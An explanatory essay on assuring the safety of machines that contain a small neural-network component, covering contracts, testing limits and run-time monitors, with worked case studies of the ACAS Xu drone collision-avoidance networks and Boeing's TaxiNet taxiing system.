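# Safety when only a small component of an AI system is opaque

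## What an opaque component is, and what an assurance argument must show

Most of the software in a robot, a car or an aircraft is ordinary code, which engineers write, read and test line by line. Many newer systems also contain a neural network, which engineers trained on examples and whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain by reading it. Such a part is an *opaque component*. The code around it is *legible*, which means that people, or exact tools such as proof checkers, can read, understand and check it. To vouch for the safety of the whole system, someone has to work out how much assurance the legible code provides when the rest is opaque.

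For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels along city pavements under route rules written in a few hundred lines of code. The robot must follow the mapped route, never exceed 1.5 metres per second, wait at a crossing until the signal turns green, and brake when something blocks the path. The braking rule depends on an obstacle detector, a neural network that receives a camera image ten times a second and outputs one bit, "blocked" or "clear", for the next three metres of pavement. An engineer can read the rules in an afternoon, but can't tell from reading the detector's few million numbers whether it will output "blocked" when there is a pushchair ahead at dusk.

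### Interfaces, specifications and the closed loop

The detector's *interface* is everything that passes into and out of it. It takes in images and outputs one bit. The interface also includes timing, because if the bit arrives a second late, the robot will be a metre and a half closer to whatever is in front of it.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a component or system must or must not do. It is easy to specify that the robot as a whole must never drive into a person, but harder to specify what its detector must do. A rule such as "Output 'blocked' when there is an obstacle within three metres" requires someone to define an obstacle in terms of pixels, and to decide whether a plastic bag, a puddle or a low chain counts. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, attribute much of the difficulty of analysing such systems to the lack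 of a precise specification for perception, because unit tests, modular design and formal proof all start from a specification. The robot's own specification concerns distances and speeds in the street, which engineers know how to handle, rather than pixels.

Miao and colleagues write the behaviour of such a machine in one line:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x(t) is the physical state at time t, which includes where the robot is, how fast it moves and where people stand. The environment e includes conditions such as light and rain. Perception h consists of the camera and the network together. The controller g turns the output of h into a command, and the physics f turns the command into the next state. In the delivery robot, g is the route rules, and the opaque part is inside h. The system is safe if no permitted starting state, in any permitted environment, ever leads to a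 state on the unsafe list.

That is a *closed-loop* property, because it concerns the repeated effect of the outputs on a world that feeds back into the inputs. An *open-loop* property concerns one output alone, such as the share of test images that the detector labels correctly. A robot whose detector has an open-loop accuracy of 99% may be very safe or dangerous. If the robot needs half a metre to stop, it can travel two and a half metres after an object comes into range before it must brake. That takes about 1.7 seconds, or sixteen images, so a single miss is harmless but sixteen in a row cause a collision. If errors were independent, a detector that misses one image in a hundred would practically never miss sixteen in a row. But images a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and a detector that misses the pushchair once will probably keep missing it.

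### Assurance cases, contracts and the trusted base

An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have since adopted it. Each case covers only its stated use, so a case for running the robot on dry pavements in daylight does not cover running it in snow.

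In the argument, engineers can describe each component by a *contract*, a promise that if its inputs meet the stated assumptions, its outputs meet the stated guarantees. Suppose the detector's contract is that, given a clean lens and daylight, it outputs "blocked" before the robot comes within two metres of any stationary object taller than 20 centimetres, and keeps doing so. The contract for the rules and brakes is that if they receive "blocked" at least one metre before the object, the robot stops short of it. The detector's guarantee satisfies the assumption in the second contract, so together the contracts imply that, in daylight and with a clean lens, the robot does not hit stationary objects taller than 20 centimetres. They do not cover a running child or a dog's lead. Formal rules govern when contracts can be combined this way.

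The *trusted base* consists of the parts that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For the guarantee just described, it includes the brakes, the rules, the processor that runs the rules, and the detector. For the guarantee that the robot never enters a crossing on red, it need not include the detector if the robot receives the signal by radio.

Another difficulty is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a component was tested on and those it meets in use. Engineers may test the detector in June, but in November it will meet wet leaves, low sun and umbrellas. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between what someone has proved about a model and what is true of the real machine, and gives "no distribution shift" as an example. If that assumption fails, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply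 to the robot in use. The paper surveyed 104 research papers and labelled their assumptions. Sensing and perception, where the opaque component tends to be, accounted for only 8.5% of the labels, against 53.8% for modelling.

### Three senses of "small"

The detector may be a tiny fraction of the robot's software. Whether that makes it a small safety problem depends on what "small" means.

A network can be small in the sense that it has few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small networks are easier to check, because exact tools can analyze a few hundred units but not many millions. But a small network that labels a pedestrian "clear" does as much damage as a large one that makes the same mistake.

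A component can also have a narrow interface. The detector's output has two possible values, so an engineer can check what every route rule does when the output is wrong. An engineer cannot check every possible error this way if the component returns free text or a full steering trajectory. However, a narrow output limits only the variety of a component's errors, and each error may still have consequences that are just as bad.

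In the third sense, a component is small if it has little authority over what happens. An assessor can gauge this by assuming that the component always produces the worst possible output and working out the result. If the detector's one-bit output is always "clear", the robot drives into everything in its path. A language model that composes greetings for the same robot's screen has billions of parameters and produces unrestricted text, but the worst it can do is insult a customer, because it has no authority over the wheels.

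A component's authority therefore depends on how it is connected to the rest of the system, and can change while the network stays the same. If the robot also has a laser rangefinder, and the rules brake when either the rangefinder or the network reports an obstacle, the network can only add stops. At worst, it halts the robot for no reason, and safety no longer depends on it for any object within the laser's reach. A component can also have authority over the finished machine without having an output in it, since some opaque components are used only during training.

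### Why testing the whole robot is weak evidence

An engineer could ignore the parts, run the complete robot for a long time and count injuries. This works well for frequent failures, but rare ones require very long test distances. Suppose every kilometre carries the same small, independent chance F of an injury. The chance of n kilometres in a row without an injury is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, that chance must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or roughly 3/F. A claim of less than one injury per ten million kilometres therefore requires thirty million kilometres without any. A hundred robots covering 20 kilometres a day each would need 41 years to travel that far, and a single injury along the way would raise the required distance to about 47 million kilometres.

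Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. To demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. That is enough to compare rates of more common events, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It still does not report fatal crashes separately, because the mileage is too low for a statistically significant comparison. The total also combines miles from many software releases, so it is not a test of the current one.

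Requirements in civil aviation are stricter. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) discuss equipment that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/F rule, demonstrating this would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. Fast computers let engineers simulate a great deal of operation, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that this introduces doubt about the test apparatus and the method for judging whether a run has passed.

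Understanding the legible parts of a system can reduce the amount of testing that the whole system requires. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) considers an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. To show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, this assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million. According to the paper, one legitimate source of such confidence is a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

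All of this assumes that the machine stays the same, and learned components rarely do. When engineers edit a route rule, they can read the change and repeat the tests that it affects. They can't read the changes in a retrained network this way, and its average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. Two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%, as *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) illustrates. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the effect on nine chemistry benchmarks. Between two trainings on different random resamples of the same data, accuracy moved by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules changed label. Their training sets held fewer than 5,000 molecules, so those percentages are a poor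 guide to a detector trained on millions of images. The mechanism is the same, however. A new detector that is better on average may miss the black umbrella that the old one caught, and kilometres driven with the old detector are no evidence that the new one will catch it.

### Why proof rarely covers everything

A mathematical proof would cover every case, including those that no test reached. Such a proof is realistic for the route rules but usually not for the whole robot, partly because the number of possible inputs is so large. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, count the possible inputs to a network that classifies colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels: 256 to the power of 1.8 million, a number with more than four million digits. Exact tools do not need to try the pictures one by one, but verifying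 even simple networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A proof that the detector recognises every obstacle also needs the missing specification, in this case a definition of "obstacle". Păsăreanu and colleagues found no consensus on what correctness means for learned components in general. A proof about the closed loop also needs a mathematical model of the street, with its dogs, cyclists and weather. If the model leaves out cyclists, the robot may hit one even though the theorem is true. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of a system turns out to be false.

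### Three strategies

If neither testing nor proof can show that the whole system is safe, engineers can still design the system, or the assurance argument, so that less depends on the opaque component.

*Compositional verification* means checking components separately and deriving a property of the whole system from the results. Engineers use exact tools to show that the rules and brakes meet their contract. For the detector's contract, they gather what evidence they can, perhaps a proof for some regions of its input and a measured error rate elsewhere. Where they rely on tests instead of proof, the guarantee for the whole system is also empirical. The practical advantage is that after retraining the detector, engineers only have to redo its part of the argument, as long as its contract stays the same. They still need to find the weakest contract for the opaque component that would keep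 the system safe, and to determine whether the component meets it.

A *neurosymbolic system* combines learned networks with explicit rules, logic, search or programs. The delivery robot is a crude example. In a more deliberate design, a network might propose a detour around roadworks, and a legible program would accept the detour only if every metre lay on mapped pavement or a marked crossing. The program can check the detour because the map contains all the information it needs. It has no such check on the detector, so if the detector wrongly reports "clear", even faultless rules will let the robot drive on. For any neurosymbolic design, one has to ask whether the legible part can catch a wrong output from the network or can only reason correctly from it.

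The other option is to let the network act and prepare for its mistakes. A *run-time monitor* checks during operation whether the opaque component may keep acting. If not, a *fallback*, a simpler and trusted behaviour, takes over. The laser rangefinder could serve as a monitor, with a circuit that cuts the motor and applies the brakes. A monitor can also guard the assumptions of a contract, as Păsăreanu and colleagues propose: a light meter could halt the robot at dusk, when conditions are no longer covered by the detector's evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that how often a safety subsystem succeeds depends on the situations the learned part gets it into, so a success rate measured with one detector may not hold for the next. The robot's location matters too, because halting is harmless on a wide pavement but dangerous on a tram line. The designer must establish whether the monitor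 will detect trouble in time, by means that do not fail along with the network, and whether the fallback is safe from wherever the robot is at that moment.

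## Collision avoidance for drones: neural networks in place of a lookup table

Unlike the delivery robot's detector, which has no precise specification, the opaque component of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, has a complete one. This is rare, and it is true here because engineers trained the component to reproduce an existing table of outputs. ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's redesign of the collision warning system on all large airliners. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in the position and course of a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right". A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

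The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. With so few inputs and only five possible outputs, the interface is very narrow. The component still has great authority, because a wrong turn can cause a collision.

### From a table to 45 networks

Engineers computed the table before any flight. They wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move, in which the main goal was to avoid collisions and a lesser goal was to avoid needless alerts. They then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in every state of the model. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the best score. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016)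 reports that the table covers 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers.

That is too much for the computers on most aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give the example of a flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They simulated 1.5 million encounters, most of them designed to be near misses, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. The network also raised slightly fewer alerts.

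A later version used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks, each of which has 300 units in six layers of 50. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) later proposed combining such networks with part of the table. One of these papers reports that the networks reduce memory use by a factor of about 27 and the other by a factor of more than 1,000, partly because the figures measure different things.

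| Memory | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of gigabytes | The full output of the dynamic programming | Julian and colleagues |
| Over 2 GB | The table after engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, where scores vary smoothly | Julian and colleagues |
| At least 4 GB | The memory needed to install the thinned-out table on an aircraft | Christensen and colleagues |
| 2.4 MB or 5 MB | The single network, in memory or as a text file | Julian and colleagues |
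| Under 3 MB | The 45 networks | Katz and colleagues |
| 150 MB | The 45 networks | Damour and colleagues |

The last figure is hard to explain. Each of the 45 networks has 13,305 parameters, so together they have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. In later slides, Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's coauthors, gives 3 MB.

### Proofs about single outputs

Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that cover every input in a region, not only those tried in simulations, and built a tool called Reluplex to find them. Each unit in the ACAS Xu networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex therefore leaves the cases open, and splits the problem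 into a unit's two cases only when it keeps having to correct that unit. To prove a property, the tool searches for an input that violates it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds throughout the region.

One of the ten properties tested is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the drone. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours. Another property was that one network, at a large vertical separation and after a "weak left", would output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave a different output, contradicting the table, so the engineers planned to retrain it. A third search, for strong turns at large vertical separation, ran out of time.

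Even with so few inputs, the right properties were difficult to write down. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower than the drone. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks on which the search finished. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Damour and colleagues object that the ten properties have no explicit link to the official standard for ACAS Xu and are too few to certify the system.

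Direct verification has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network on the most time-consuming property for the 41 networks where it succeeded, and timed out on four more. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools that still includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, now with a limit of 116 seconds each.

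The tools can also handle larger networks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that cuts a network into consecutive pieces and links them by contracts, so an existing verification tool never has to hold the whole network in memory. It is hard to find guarantees that are both true and tight enough to be useful. In the paper's worked example, a quick calculation bounds two intermediate values within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose to prove the desired property of the final output. CoVeNN then samples some inputs, for which the values stay within ±2 and ±4. It tries an intermediate guess of ±3 and ±5, which the tool can't prove. But the failed attempt yields proven bounds of ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to complete the proof.

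CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties across seven networks, while the best existing tool proved 14 on its own. The largest network had 110 layers and about a million units, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties. All 140 were robustness properties, which hold when a small change to a given input hardly changes the output. Such a property can hold even when the original output is wrong, for example when a network labels a pushchair "clear".

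Anyone relying on these proofs must also trust the verification tool. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not guaranteed to be sound. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the checks on reported counterexamples, partly because the same network can produce slightly different outputs in different software.

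### Working backwards from collisions

All the properties so far are open-loop. A network may always order a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and still steer the drone into it over the next minute. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the 45 networks steer a drone second by second. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that obeys each advisory at once and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Noise or delay therefore could not have caused any collision they found.

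An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, which is outside the system's range. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet (150 metres) of each other horizontally at the same altitude. Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible collisions into groups. Four squares cover the positions within 500 feet. There are 11 bands of drone speed, 12 bands of intruder speed, 240 bands of heading and five possible previous advisories, and the aircraft either stay at the same altitude throughout or approach each other vertically. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 groups.
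2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion are simple enough to run backwards exactly, given the advisory that the drone was following.
3. They checked in which of those earlier states the networks would really have output that advisory. A region contains infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran changed the system by rounding its state to a grid before it reaches the network. They then only had to run the network on a finite number of inputs, which works for a network of any size or design.
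4. They discarded the grid cells where the output did not match and went back another second from the rest. If no cells remained, no encounter could end in that group of collisions. If they reached a state more than 60,760 feet apart, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

The search found collisions, usually within a minute. Because the search used rounded inputs, Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, and the aircraft collided again. If a replay does not end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process must eventually produce either a collision with the original networks or a proof that the rounded version is safe. That proof would not cover the original networks, because their outputs between grid points remain unchecked.

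In one of the collisions, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone from behind. The drone flies at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) and the intruder at 1,100 feet per second (about 1,200 km/h), and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. Their starting positions and speeds imply that they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. For seven seconds the networks output "clear of conflict". Then they command a right turn and keep the drone turning through almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart. Engineers often judge collision avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of collisions in simulation. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

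Another collision may be due to how the system represents angles. When the intruder passes directly behind the drone, the angle recorded for its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. In this 159-second encounter, the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" at that moment, a few seconds before the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes many errors in similar networks, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly. Engineers can make this change to the network's inputs without understanding its internals, though they would have to retrain it.

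Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast drones only. With inputs again rounded, they succeeded for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But they found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks. The proof has little practical use because the standards for ACAS Xu cover ground speeds only up to 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second.

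To see whether ordinary testing would have found the same problems, Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of random simulations. Each batch had 1.5 million runs, the number used in the original evaluation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. With vertical movement, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no drone faster than 452 feet per second had a collision, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

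The result concerns networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran did not run the table itself through the same encounters, so some of the collisions may come from the table instead of the compression. In one case, the networks output a turn command as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way, so a perfect copy of the table might also fail to prevent the collision.

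Other researchers have obtained closed-loop proofs with different methods. One earlier analysis worked forwards and proved safety for a simplified system with fixed speeds, using 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran needed about a minute for the rounded version of the larger networks at the same speeds, though the forward method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt and colleagues (2026) verified a complete system with a neural controller in a general-purpose proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. They know of no earlier result of this kind.

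### Keeping the table where the network differs

Damour and colleagues treat the lookup table as the specification and require the network to agree with it, so they don't have to decide which properties a network should have. Where the network disagrees with the table, the aircraft uses the relevant part of the table, which it carries on board.

The method divides the space of inputs into boxes, with corners at neighbouring entries of the table. For each box, verification tools find every advisory the network can output inside it. The network passes if each of these is also among the table's advisories for that box. A fast tool that overestimates the range of outputs settles the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower exact tools, including Reluplex, take two to three days on the rest. Boxes where agreement remains unproved go on a list, together with their table entries. In flight, a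 small program checks the current state against the list, using the table if the state lies in a listed box and the network otherwise.

This resembles a run-time monitor with a fallback, but unlike the monitors in self-driving cars, the program does not need to recognise danger during the flight, because engineers locate every possible disagreement before takeoff. The trusted base still includes the table, the verification tools and the program that finds the right box, but not the training process. If engineers retrain the network, they can repeat the comparison and replace the list.

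Damour and colleagues did this only for two aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. That left 304,000 boxes, 1/121 of the number in the full space. They justify the fixed speeds by saying that these are usually the worst case and that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. But in the collisions that Bak and Tran's simulations found between aircraft at the same altitude, the drone's speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's 998. At the same rate, covering all speeds would take most of a year of computing, although the work would be easy to divide among many machines.

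The definition of agreement is also looser than it sounds. In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, and the network must match it. In the others, the corners have different advisories, and the network may output any of them. For example, if one corner has "strong left" and another has "strong right", either output passes anywhere in the box.

The list is tiny compared with the original table, although published figures for its size conflict. Each box needs 24 bytes for its position. Damour and colleagues put the total at 974 kB for the networks that Katz and colleagues had verified, and at about 4 kB for two sets that Damour's group trained. Christensen and colleagues, describing the same study, give 162 kB and 39 kB for its best configurations.

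Christensen and colleagues built a variant for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one with horizontal advisories and one with vertical advisories. They ran the networks on every entry of the table, instead of proving agreement across boxes, and stored each entry that the networks got wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest entry, as in Bak and Tran's rounded version, so it uses only inputs that have been checked.

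In the horizontal system, the networks were right for 99.65% of entries, and the whole system took up 4.8 MB. In the vertical system they were right for 97.77%, but the table is so large that the entries they got wrong took up 221 MB, compared with 1.4 MB for the networks. Both systems would fit on the 512 MB computer. Real ACAS Xu would need much more memory, because its full range of speeds and distances requires over 20,000 times as many entries per network as the simplified horizontal system. The guarantee does not depend on how good the networks are, because a badly trained network makes the stored part of the table larger but does not change the combined output.

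### Errors in the table

The hybrid is therefore at best as safe as the table. The table's 600 million numbers are too many for a person to read, but exact tools can check them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this for a related table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. That table came from a development version of ACAS X for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn.

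For each advisory, the researchers used geometry to work out the regions where an intruder can be without a collision if the pilot follows the advisory. They allowed the pilot up to five seconds to react and assumed that both aircraft otherwise fly straight. They used a theorem prover to confirm that an aircraft will not collide if it receives only advisories that these regions allow. Then they compared the regions with the table, entry by entry. Large parts of the table passed, but they found situations in which following its advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision, and reported these to the developers.

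Not every such entry is an error. The method rejects an advisory that is unsafe if the pilot follows it indefinitely, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. In some situations no advisory can help, such as when two aircraft flying head-on are already too close to manoeuvre. The analysis also does not directly apply to the table for drones.

In simulations by Julian and colleagues, the network had fewer collisions than the table it was trained to copy. In one encounter, both commanded a left turn, but the network did so earlier, and the drone passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, the drone turned too late, reversed direction to try to pass behind the intruder, and collided with it. The table has entries only at grid points, and the system uses the nearest entry for any state in between, whereas the network's output changes more smoothly. A hybrid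 that overrides the network with the table may therefore remove improvements as well as errors.

For certification, the table's main advantage is that it belongs to a standard the authorities have already accepted. An applicant can then try to show that the new system does the same as the old one, which is a much narrower claim than that it prevents collisions. In their 120-element assurance case, Damour and colleagues also raise the objection that agreement with standardised data may not be enough, and they answer it with simulated flights that compare the hybrid with the full table.

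### What aviation authorities ask for

Conventional rules for aviation software assume that engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and test them, but a trained network has no such lines. Developers have still shown that some learned components can meet the existing rules up to level C, on a scale where level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. According to Christensen and colleagues, more critical components need additional methods designed for machine learning.

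The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate and to show that it behaves stably throughout those conditions, including in unusual cases. They must verify the trained model against its requirements, then verify the version that runs on the aircraft. They must also quantify how well the model's performance carries over from its training data to new inputs. EASA acknowledges that the statistical theory for this usually gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks.

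Christensen and colleagues argue that their hybrid meets the last requirement without statistics, because they have checked every input the network will ever receive. Such a check is possible only because ACAS Xu, unlike a camera network, has few inputs and a table with the right answer for each.

A proposed third issue of EASA's paper extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general. It also splits the requirement about new inputs into two parts, one that developers must address before training and one after. Christensen and colleagues expect exhaustive checking to satisfy only the second part. In August 2026, they reported that the proposal was still open for consultation, so they used the 2024 issue as their main reference.

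A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, which set technical standards for aviation, is writing the industry's own standard, AS6983. In 2021, Damour and colleagues already based their assurance case on the group's work. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues warned in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) that parts of their argument for ACAS Xu might have to change to fit the final text. As of August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

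## An aircraft that taxis by camera: replacing the network with its measured errors

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of an airport taxiway, using a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet. Exhaustive checks like those for ACAS Xu are infeasible here, because each input image consists of 216,000 numbers (360 by 200 pixels in three colours), compared with seven input numbers for ACAS Xu.

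TaxiNet estimates two quantities from each camera image: the aircraft's *offset*, its distance from the centre line in metres, and its *heading*, the angle between its nose and the line. A legible controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The system has two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it will leave the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

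Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the risk of violating these requirements without modelling the camera or the inside of the network. They measured how often the network's estimates are wrong, replaced the camera and the network with those error rates, and analysed the resulting system with exact tools.

### A table of errors

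The researchers divided the offset into five bands, from far left to far right, and the heading into three: left, straight and right. "Straight" covers everything within about 12 degrees of the centre line. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position. For heading, the results were as follows:

| True heading | Output "left" | Output "straight" | Output "right" |
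|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A similar table covers the offset. The size of these tables depends only on the number of bands, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would not need larger ones. Engineers only need to run the network to fill in the tables.

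The rest of the model is transparent. The controller can tell the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. In the simplified physics, a turn command moves a centred, straight-pointing aircraft one band over in both heading and offset. Together, the error rates, the controller and the physics form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker, a program that adds up the probabilities of all paths to a forbidden state, can analyse 30 steps of this chain in less than a tenth of a second.

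For two steps, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight. It can exceed 35 degrees if it turns right twice:

1. **First right turn.** Usually this happens because TaxiNet gets the offset right (84.2%) but outputs "left" for the heading (30.4%), so the controller corrects an error that does not exist. The chance of this is 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Less often, TaxiNet places the aircraft left of the centre line, which adds 0.010. The total is 0.266, and the aircraft is now right of the line and heading right.
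2. **Second right turn.** The controller repeats the command if TaxiNet outputs "centre" for the offset (33.9%) and "left" for the heading (10.7%). With a small addition for rarer combinations, the chance is 0.037.

Multiplying these gives 0.0098, or about 1%. The mirror-image path, with two left turns, adds almost nothing, because TaxiNet never output "right" for an aircraft that was heading left.

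When the aircraft is heading right, the network's most common error is to output "straight". This rarely causes a second right turn, but it can let the aircraft drift towards the edge. From the same starting position, the published probabilities imply a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps. An overall accuracy figure would count both kinds of error alike, even though they lead to different failures.

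These percentages apply to a very coarse model, in which a single command can swing the aircraft through a heading band more than 23 degrees wide. They are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues also simplified the model by treating errors in offset and heading as independent.

The error rates are estimates. TaxiNet output "right" for none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, but by the 3/F rule this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.14%. The researchers used another tool to turn this uncertainty into confidence intervals for the risk of the whole system. The tool could not analyze more than four steps within two hours, and it reached four only because they left out errors that never occurred in the data.

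### Rejecting doubtful images

The same study added a run-time monitor, called a guard. The researchers used a separate set of 5,554 images to look for patterns inside the network that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern has eight conditions on the values of particular units. It appeared in 755 images, and the estimate was bad in every one. The guard can check these conditions while the network runs, because the network computes the values anyway. If an image matches a pattern, the system discards it and takes another.

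Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the guard. On these, TaxiNet's accuracy was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for offset, up from 62%. These gains are modest, but the system's risks in the worked example fall by more than half, from 0.98% to 0.43% for an excessive heading within two steps and from 0.91% to 0.40% for leaving the taxiway within three steps. The heading risk falls mainly because TaxiNet makes its most dangerous error much less often. With the guard, it outputs "left" for 4.8% of right-heading aircraft instead of 10.7%.

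If the guard rejects too many images in a row, the system aborts or switches to a fallback. The published model sets the limit at ten. If each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, independent of the last, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But glare or a dirty lens that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Suppose each rejection gives the next image a 90% chance of being rejected too. The chance of ten in a row is then 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%. The model also assumes the aircraft stays where it is while the camera takes new images.

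Correlated errors would also raise the risk in the worked example, though by less. If a shadow on the taxiway caused the first output of "left" and was still in view one step later, TaxiNet might output "left" again regardless of the true heading. The chance of a second right turn would then rise from 0.037 to about 0.34, and the two-step risk from 1% to 9%.

### Bright and dark images

In calculating their numbers, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the 11,108 images are independent samples from that mix. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues tested what happens when the mix changes. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark groups and made a separate error table for each. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright images and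 54% in dark ones.

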